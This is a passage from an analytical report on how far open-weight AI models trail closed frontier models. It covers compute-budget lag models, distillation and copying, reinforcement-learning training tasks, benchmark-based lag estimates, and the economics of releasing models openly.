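The middle row is closest to the situation of some companies, since OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was 23 to 35 times that of Z.ai and MiniMax. In the bottom row, the follower's budget stays flat while the leader's keeps growing, so the follower's budget as a share of the leader's shrinks by a factor of 3.5 each year. The lag therefore grows each year by ln(3.5) ÷ ln(15.75) years, or about 5½ months. The follower's models still improve, but in twelve months they advance only as far as the frontier does in about 6½.

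Because C cancels, the lag depends on the ratio between the two budgets, not on the absolute price of a frontier model. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 10 months behind whether the leader spends $10 million or $10 billion. Premise 1 of the closing-window claim, that costs are rising fast, can therefore be true without the lag growing. But to keep the lag from growing, a follower that spends $100 million today must spend $1.2 billion two years from now and $4.3 billion three years from now.

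Holding the ratio does not guarantee a share of the world's best hardware, which also depends on politics. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. CNAS warned in 2024 that, if export controls worked perfectly, Chinese developers stuck with older chips would face a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027. It expected them to be two to three years behind the frontier as long as better methods stayed public. The best Chinese models have been much closer to the frontier than that.

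The value of h could easily be wrong, but the result is not very sensitive to it. If training efficiency improves by anywhere from 2 to 50 times a year, which is Ho's range, a follower with a tenth of the budget and d = 1 is between 5 and 12 months behind. The model also leaves out a lot. However much money a follower has, it needs some weeks to work out what the leader did and then perhaps three months to train. The model also treats all spending as divisible, but a developer may need a minimum number of good researchers and a cluster of a certain size before it can train anything competitive.

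Imitation causes the biggest problem for the formula. If a follower has 30 percent of the leader's budget and d is 4, then rd is more than 1 and the formula gives a negative lag, wrongly implying that a developer could overtake the leader by copying it. The formula also counts some of the benefit of distillation twice, because part of the measured rise in training efficiency comes from distillation. Ho thinks that better data, including data generated by stronger models, explains much of that rise. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, it would have risen a millionfold in that time, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that.

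Finally, using a single h assumes that every developer gains equally from a new method, but some methods work better the more compute a developer has. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the gain rose by a factor of roughly 2.6 for every tenfold increase in scale. These runs were tiny, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for models a hundred million times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a developer has to test such a method at many scales to know how much it helps. Only rich developers can afford much of this testing.

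### Inventing and copying methods

The discussion so far has assumed a value for d. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho, examines how large d could be. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho considers three ways a developer might offset a tenfold gap: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each offsets the gap only if it helps developers with smaller budgets more than it helps the leaders.

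Developers with smaller budgets also invent new techniques. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and compares several attempts at the same task. Companies short of compute have a reason to try risky ideas that save it, while a leader may not want to risk them on a run that costs a hundred times more. But testing ideas also takes compute, and Ho notes that the biggest advances of the past decade, including the transformer and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), came from Google and OpenAI. It doesn't look realistic for developers with smaller budgets to plan on inventing more than the leaders every year.

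Pay is harder to interpret. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Ho takes this gap as a sign that the leaders attract the best people. But it also means that a Chinese developer can hire two or three researchers for the price of one in San Francisco, so comparing budgets in dollars overstates the difference in what they can buy.

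Copying looks more promising. In one of Ho's examples, a small academic team in 2021 built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the first results from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of its design. Ho estimates that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹. RoseTTAFold came close to the frontier but didn't reach it, scoring 80.3 on the standard contest measure against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. In language models, several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Ho has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

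That last case, if true, shows that rich companies copy too, which limits how far copying can narrow the gap. They can copy an open model more easily than a poor company can copy a closed one, because developers of open models usually publish their methods. Researchers also change jobs in both directions. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times more on experiments and other research than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could learn everything they needed from the leaders. Ho also cites an economics study in which a 10 percent rise in similar firms' research raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3 percent. The study isn't a close match for the question, but it hardly suggests an effect large enough to replace nine tenths of a compute budget.

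### Distillation

Ho finds the third route, distillation, the most plausible. Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next word. Outsiders can't usually see those probabilities, so they train on the larger model's answers instead. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers this way. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could have yielded about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). That would be plenty, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models.

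Those smaller models are the clearest public test. DeepSeek trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on examples from R1. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25 percent. Size is the number of weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
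|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH and about 70 percent on the two harder tests, at less than a fifth of the size. Ho estimates that distillation cut the first-stage compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. The difference between these estimates is a reason to distrust both. A developer can use distillation to score very well on one popular benchmark and still have a mediocre model.

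Evidence from a broader range of tasks suggests that distillation brings savings of several times. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, seem to be several times smaller than the originals, judging by how fast they run. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the small models do noticeably worse on questions that require knowing many facts. These studies all measure different things, so a value of d around 4 is only a reasonable reading of them.

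In all these cases, someone had already paid to train the teacher model. Distillation moves a capability into a cheaper model but does not, by itself, produce a capability that no model has had before. A developer that depends on distillation to keep up therefore needs a leading developer to build stronger models first and to keep selling access to the best ones.

The most famous case of catching up probably involved all three routes. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks. Ho's guess, which Ho calls speculative, is that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times as much as R1. It assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute in the later stages. If the guess is right, DeepSeek was about four months behind with a tenth of the compute, exactly what the formula gives for d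 = 4. The match is weak evidence for the formula, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would lengthen the true lag. Reasoning was also an unusually large advance that was easy to imitate once people knew it worked, and a follower can't count on such an advance every year.

Ho concludes that distillation might narrow a tenfold gap several times over without closing it, and that compute-poor developers "probably can't fully make up for" the rest, but acknowledges that there is little evidence. Ho's simple explanation for why open models have not fallen far behind is that the ratio between the leaders' compute and the followers' may not have changed much. Ho only weakly believes this, since the gap in training compute for individual models has grown somewhat, but it is what the lag formula would predict.

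### Why the gap has not grown more

Lambert had expected open models to fall further behind, and was surprised that they hadn't. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he wrote that they had always been 6 to 18 months behind and that many analysts were "bewildered" by this. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand of the start-up Prime Intellect, he says that by July 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the gap seemed to be shrinking.

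One possible reason is how performance scales with compute. Lambert suggests that if performance rises with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of performance. A developer that always spends a fixed fraction of a larger rival's budget would then trail by a constant amount, even as the difference in dollars becomes enormous.

Lambert and Brand have other explanations. Chinese developers may get more out of each dollar because salaries are lower and because teams of 200 or 300 people concentrate on making one model good. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. These companies also have few customers compared with OpenAI, so they use less of their compute to serve them. And they have more chips than they used to, because some rent or buy restricted chips through countries such as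 Malaysia, and because Huawei makes more of its own. If these explanations are right, r has been larger than the published budgets suggest. Some of these advantages could disappear, since a company that succeeds will have more customers to serve.

Lambert gives distillation a smaller role than Ho does. He wrote in Interconnects in the spring that it helps Chinese developers but "it's not a panacea", and that new rules against it would not decide how far open models trail. He argues that other developers can freely distil from open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but have not caught up with those models by doing so. He also argues that the strongest teacher model is often not the best one. Researchers have repeatedly used stronger models to try to improve on an open set of reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B, an old and fairly weak model, but have not found a reliable way to do so.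 Lambert isn't sure that unlimited access to Claude's reasoning would make Ai2's Olmo smarter.

The technology writer Ben Thompson takes the opposite view, arguing that reinforcement learning has made distillation more valuable because a follower can use a strong closed model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them all with a frontier model would be slow and "insanely expensive". At an assumed ten cents each, grading the 100 million attempts in Beam's training would cost $10 million. Reflection could afford that, and for MiniMax it would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on research compute. Grading long attempts at difficult tasks could cost far more. Lambert's point about speed seems stronger, because chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars would sit idle waiting for another company's server.

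Ho and Lambert both think that distillation helps but isn't enough, and that followers must do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Ho giving more weight to the compute gap and Lambert to the fact that open models have stayed close despite it.

### Practice tasks and real users

Reinforcement learning could still make it harder for smaller developers to keep up, because some of what it needs is easier to keep secret than a model's answers. It requires a large supply of tasks, each with an instruction, a simulated workplace (such as a copy of a website or a software project with a bug in it), and a grader that checks the result. Customers can see what the finished model does, but not the tasks used to train it. Interconnects argues that a rival could once train on a model's complete answers, but that the tasks now matter most and "these are much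 easier to hide". Lambert expects the gap to widen most in fields such as law and health care, where good training material isn't on the public web.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI in early 2026. A single task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and a convincing copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack could cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on such material over a year. Frontier companies were building more of it themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. One founder said developers behind the frontier preferred to train on recorded examples of good work, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

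These prices do not make the method unaffordable, though. At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. One company estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for every task they train on, so using the tasks costs more than buying them. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so a follower can buy non-exclusive tasks at the same price as everyone else. It may get them cheaper by waiting. A model learns nothing from a task if it succeeds or fails on every attempt, and developers may drop a task when their model solves it about 70 percent of the time. A task that has become too easy for a leader's model could be about right for a weaker one. Lambert and Brand have heard that Chinese companies are starting to buy this kind of data from outside suppliers, though they don't know how much.

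A follower can't buy a large number of users. When people use a coding assistant at work, they set it realistic problems and show by their reactions whether it solved them, and its developer can train on that. Lambert calls this "the first clear technical area" in which closed developers can dominate open ones. The advantage could also compound, since a better model attracts more users and more users improve the model. It is hard to tell from outside whether that is happening on a scale that matters. Open developers also have some users. Moonshot and Z.ai sell coding subscriptions that run on their published models, and demand has been strong. In July, Brand noticed that DeepSeek was updating a preview of its next model daily and took this as a sign of fast feedback from users. Lambert thought that DeepSeek might just be uploading snapshots from an unfinished training run.

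## How far open models trail closed ones, and whether the gap is growing

If rising costs are already pushing open developers out, the lag should be growing. In the simple lag model, the lag stays constant if open developers' budgets grow as fast as the leaders'. If their budgets stay flat while frontier costs rise 3.5-fold a year, the lag grows by about 5½ months a year. If they stop releasing better models, it grows by twelve months a year.

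Most published estimates of the lag fall between two and ten months. They differ mainly because researchers measure it in different ways, which makes it hard to see any change over time.

### How to compute a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the technical writer Raschka (2026) measured how long each major open-weight model trailed closed ones. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

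Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open model had scored higher, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

The lag therefore drops when a better open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so researchers who measure it only on release days get lower figures than those who average over all days. If every new leading open model arrived 64 days behind and was replaced after three months, the release-day figure would be 64 days, but the average over all days would be about 109.

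This kind of lag is backward-looking: it is the time since closed models first matched today's best open one. A forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that yet, so estimates depend on extending trend lines, but it matters more to someone waiting for an open version of a new capability. In July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the best Chinese model was about five months behind on the backward-looking measure. The same post projected that Chinese developers would need 8½ to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. All the other estimates below are of the backward-looking lag.

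### Estimates from broad tests

Epoch AI has estimated the general lag twice using its Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag had varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

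In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the index so far that year, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. To measure the gap in months, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

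This rule favors open models. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The choice of rule makes a large difference for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Under the stricter rule, it was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty interval for its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could plausibly have matched models released well after Gemini 3 Pro.

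Raschka's release-day figures show no steady growth:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was not the leading open model when it came out, so its 175-day lag is weak evidence about the open frontier. Between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the cost of a frontier training run should have risen about 17-fold at Epoch's rate of 3.5 times a year, but the leading open model's lag was about the same at the end as at the start. The comparison also starts from a high point for open models, because Meta spent heavily on Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch estimates that it took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than GPT-4 did.

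Mozilla estimated the lag using measurements from METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model could, a gap of 0.8 of a doubling. Task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so by this measure open models trail by 4.4 months.

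In Mozilla's fit, open models improve faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This forecast deserves little trust because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the closed model it cites, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026.

The most optimistic account comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took more than a year in the first era, which began with chatbots. In the second, they matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi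 K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

Three points are too few to establish a law, and the last depends on which model is taken to have opened the era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it, so by that measure the gap shrank by less than half. The method also leaves out newer closed models. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. The more useful part of the analysis may be its explanation of why the gap moves in cycles: a closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and narrow the gap. A measurement taken just before an advance will therefore show a much smaller gap than one taken just after.

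### Private and specialised tests

Open models trail closed ones by more on tests whose questions are secret. An unofficial analysis of 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026 put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. For each benchmark, it measured how long after a closed model an open one first reached each of a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards on both kinds of benchmark.

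Part of the difference could come from how people run the tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid sending them to Chinese developers and instead use other companies that host the same open models. Those companies sometimes run the models badly, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's published scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) also tested it on a set of benchmarks CAISI had chosen in advance, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

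The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in CAISI's comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | yes | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | no | 44% | 78% |
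| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | partly | 46% | 79% |

The hacking puzzles are public and have the widest gap of all, so secrecy is not the full explanation. The first three benchmarks have also become too easy to separate the best models, since when one model scores 97 percent, a better one can score at most three points higher. On CAISI's combined scale, which accounts for the difficulty of each task, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

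Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2 came out in June and was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Open models may have gained some ground, but the two lags are not strictly comparable because CAISI's later results do not include ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly.

Defenders can use the lag in hacking ability to judge how long they have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months by the summer of 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack, it got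 only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking.

AISI cautioned that open models had not yet matched the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) in July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, up from 11 for GLM-5.2. The best American models averaged 28.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, used a version of the ECI limited to cyber skills and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag in cyber skills has therefore probably shrunk since 2025, but not steadily.

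Open models also trail by about seven months in a test of visual reasoning, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test consists of questions on 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so a seven-month lag means a large difference in performance.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, measures the gap in ratings rather than months. The best closed model's lead narrowed to about half a percent in August 2024 and later grew to 3.4 percent. These percentages look small because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero. If the leaders' ratings are around 1,500, a 3.4 percent lead is about 50 points, and people would prefer the closed model about 57 percent of the time. When the lead was smallest, Llama 3.1 405B was also level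 with the closed frontier on Epoch's index, so any comparison that starts in August 2024 will show the gap widening.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails closed models depend heavily on the method used. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, puts it at least four months behind, and most likely six. The other estimates range more widely.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
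| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | about 3 months |
| Preliminary ECI score (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Overall judgement (thezvi) | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (scaling01) | more than 7 months |

Different starting dates explain a small part of this spread. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and Raschka counts from the release of the weights. Most of the spread comes from what each measure includes. Tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, and Chinese developers have concentrated on these areas. The ECI draws on a wider range of benchmarks, and success on difficult ones counts for more.

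The two indexes even show different trends. When scaling01 extended the trend lines in July, the result was that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI.

Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that the leading Chinese developers concentrate on benchmarks slightly more than their American rivals do, because they want to be seen as close behind. He thinks they can keep up on any benchmark for which someone can build similar practice tasks. He also considers their models strong, although he notices weaknesses in use, such as trouble with long inputs. The staff of SemiAnalysis preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of benchmarks.

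If tuning had a constant effect, it would make the lag look too short but wouldn't hide its growth. It could hide growth only if open developers tuned their models more and more. In the 17-benchmark analysis, lags on public and private benchmarks rose and fell together, which is some evidence against this.

The true lag may also be longer because closed developers have models they haven't released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before its limited launch in April and more than three months before the public could use Fable 5. A lag measured from public releases leaves out that time. Such delays are not new, since GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They distort the trend in the lag only if closed developers now hold models back for longer than they used to.

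In July, scaling01 suspected that the gap was growing, and argued that talk of catching up would end once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index nine weeks later. Scaling01 could reasonably object that this index, from Artificial Analysis, is not the best test, but the result counts against the idea that a new generation of closed models would leave open ones far behind.

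The same lag in months can correspond to very different gaps in capability. On December 3, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. Kimi was about three months behind the frontier and the same distance ahead of Ergo, but it trailed Claude by 31 points and led Ergo by only 14, because progress at the frontier had sped up.

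Epoch AI's figures for the gap in points and in months are also hard to reconcile. Epoch reports that the frontier on its index, the ECI, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap of May 2026 equals nearly seven months, but Epoch put it at four. Most of the difference probably comes from Epoch's generous rule for catching up, because its strict rule gave six months.

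Measuring the gap in months is more useful for estimating when a capability will become openly available, while measuring it in points is better for judging how much weaker the best open model is today. If progress accelerates, a constant lag in months will put users of open models at a growing disadvantage, which is what thezvi meant by calling the months "denser now".

### Trend or noise

The rise from three months to four in Epoch's two estimates of the gap is not evidence of a trend. Before rounding, the rise was only half a month, from 3.5 to four, and four is well inside the first estimate's interval. Epoch also changed its method between the estimates, and one averages over nearly three years while the other averages over five months. Whether Epoch uses a generous or a strict rule changes the estimate by two months, four times the apparent rise.

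Other comparisons give mixed results. The 17-benchmark analysis and Chatbot Arena show the gap widening, but both start from dates when open models were unusually close to closed ones. AISI, CAISI, and Cloutier and colleagues have all reported shorter lags over time. In September, Mozilla put the gap between the best open and closed models at 5 ECI points, below Epoch's average of 8, though one day's gap can easily differ from an average over months.

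These lags do not seem to have grown as much as the closing-window claim would predict if costs were already excluding open developers. The lag model implies that if open developers' budgets had stayed flat after DeepSeek-R1, which was 130 days behind, a new open leader in November 2026 would have been about 14 months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the same index. Even if tuning to benchmarks hid several more months of lag, the total would still be well under 14 months.

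A model's training compute is also a poor guide to how far behind it will be. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on the ECI than xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 1/86 of the estimated training compute. This is an extreme case because Grok 4 was inefficient for its cost.

A one- or two-month increase in the lag is weak evidence that open developers are losing the ability to keep up, because a single release or a different rule for measuring the lag can produce it. An increase of five or six months within a year would be much stronger evidence. By Epoch's May 2026 method, the average lag would then be nine or ten months in the first half of 2027. The increase should also appear on private benchmarks and persist after the main open developers have released new models.

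Even if the gap grew, rising costs might not be the reason. The measured lag would also grow if Moonshot and its rivals could afford to keep up but stopped publishing their best models, or if governments banned the releases. Because the lag is measured only from published models, it can be short even when developers have already decided to stop publishing.

### Chinese, American and fully open models

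Most of the short lags above are for models from Chinese companies. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. The best American one, Ergo, which had been released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

American open models led in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came out. Restricting the 17-benchmark analysis to Chinese open models hardly changes its results for the period after that release, which suggests that Chinese developers have been at or near the front of open development ever since. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch scores at 140.8, compared with 145.8 for a Qwen model Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about four months of progress. Today's difference of about three months is similar, given how uncertain both figures are.

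American open models therefore trail closed ones by about six months, compared with about three for open models as a whole. The overall lag is shorter because a few Chinese companies continue to publish their best work. If they stopped, it would immediately rise to the American figure, an increase of 84 days on Raschka's numbers, provided that American companies kept releasing models at the current pace.

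CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, rather than open models with closed ones. The two comparisons give similar results only as long as the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

All these lags are for open-weight models. There seems to be no comparable series for fully open models, which testers often leave out. Ai2 released its 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in November 2024, a month before DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch estimates that OLMo 2 used about a seventh as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch's October 2025 data has no ECI score for OLMo 2. Fully open models are almost certainly further behind than open-weight ones, but nobody knows by how many months or whether the gap is growing.

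## Why companies release expensive models, and when they stop

Open models have stayed close to closed ones because a few companies keep publishing expensive models. The closing-window claim assumes that rising training costs will make them stop. Higher costs would weaken their incentive to publish, because the more a model costs and the more it could earn, the more its owner gives up by letting everyone have it.

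### What an owner gives up

By the time a company decides whether to publish a finished model, it has already spent the training budget, and keeping the model closed won't undo that spending. The decision then depends on whether the company would gain more from publishing or from selling exclusive access, counting indirect gains such as reputation and sales of other products. Training costs matter earlier, when the company decides whether to build the model. It can keep publishing expensive models only if the gains from publishing pay for the next one, or if investors cover the difference.

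Rising training costs lead companies that gain little from releasing models openly to stop, while rising revenue gives those that could still afford it a reason to sell access instead. Companies well behind the leaders give up less revenue by releasing a model openly, because few customers would pay much for exclusive access to a weaker one.

Z.ai's experience with a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gives some idea of how much business a developer can lose by releasing a model's weights. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai published the weights and began selling access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among companies running the same model. A day later it had 12 competitors, and by September 15 it had 26, eight of them cheaper. Its share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 张's account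 of Epoch AI's research. Total use of the model grew 17 percent over the same period, but Z.ai's daily volume fell 70 percent. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

These figures overstate what the two companies lost by publishing. Some customers used the models only because other hosts were cheaper or more trusted, and would never have bought from Z.ai or DeepSeek. People who use OpenRouter are also unusually willing to switch. Still, a developer that publishes its weights can't expect to collect most of the revenue from them.

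### Lambert's forecast

In an April 2026 essay for Interconnects, Lambert explained why he expects most companies to stop releasing their best models. Training a relevant model, he wrote, is starting to cost billions of dollars rather than millions. A company that spends this much needs income, and the chips and researchers it devotes to a free model are unavailable for products that sell. As frontier models improve, companies give up more profit by releasing them for free. Investors tolerate this while money is plentiful. Lambert expects companies to stop only when investors begin to punish them for it, and he expects Chinese start-ups to face this pressure first.

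This logic mostly doesn't apply to small models, because they cost less to train and compete less with their owner's best product. Lambert expects Google, OpenAI, Arcee AI and Thinking Machines, among others, to publish many small models for customers to adapt. He therefore predicts that the number of small open models will grow while fewer and fewer companies release fully open models near the frontier.

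Lambert acknowledges that the argument depends on frontier models continuing to improve substantially. If progress stalled, open models would soon be nearly as good as the best closed ones, and exclusive access would be worth much less.

The number of companies publishing large models has since grown. Reflection, Meta and Amazon have each released one with more than 500 billion parameters. Lambert had expected a large model from Reflection and thought Meta might release something, but he said in *Podcast #21* (2026) that Amazon's Ergo "totally came out of nowhere". He had also conceded in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that there were few signs of costs driving companies out of training. The ones that had quit, such as Databricks and the Chinese start-up 01.ai, looked to him like anomalies.

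The three new releases do not refute Lambert's forecast, because they are all open-weight models and he was writing about fully open ones. He also expected the change to take years. He sees fewer companies publishing base models, the versions that exist before a model is trained to reason and act. Without a base model, outsiders can adapt the finished model but can't redo the most important part of its later training.

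### Selling chips and cloud services

Some companies can profit from a free model because it increases demand for something else they sell. Economists call such products complements. Nvidia's chips are a complement to open models because companies need more chips when they train and run their own models.

Lambert reports that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on its open-model effort. It publishes the training code for its Nemotron models and all the data it legally can, which makes the models nearly fully open. Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few very large customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each afford to design their own chips, while thousands of smaller companies would have to keep buying theirs.

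The plan pays off only if open models add more to Nvidia's profits than they cost, and Lambert isn't sure they will. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2026). Investors were apparently worried that a Chinese company had come so close to the leaders with much less computing power. If strong open models led customers to buy fewer chips, Nvidia would have no commercial reason to give them away. But a short-lived fall in share prices is weak evidence that customers would buy fewer.

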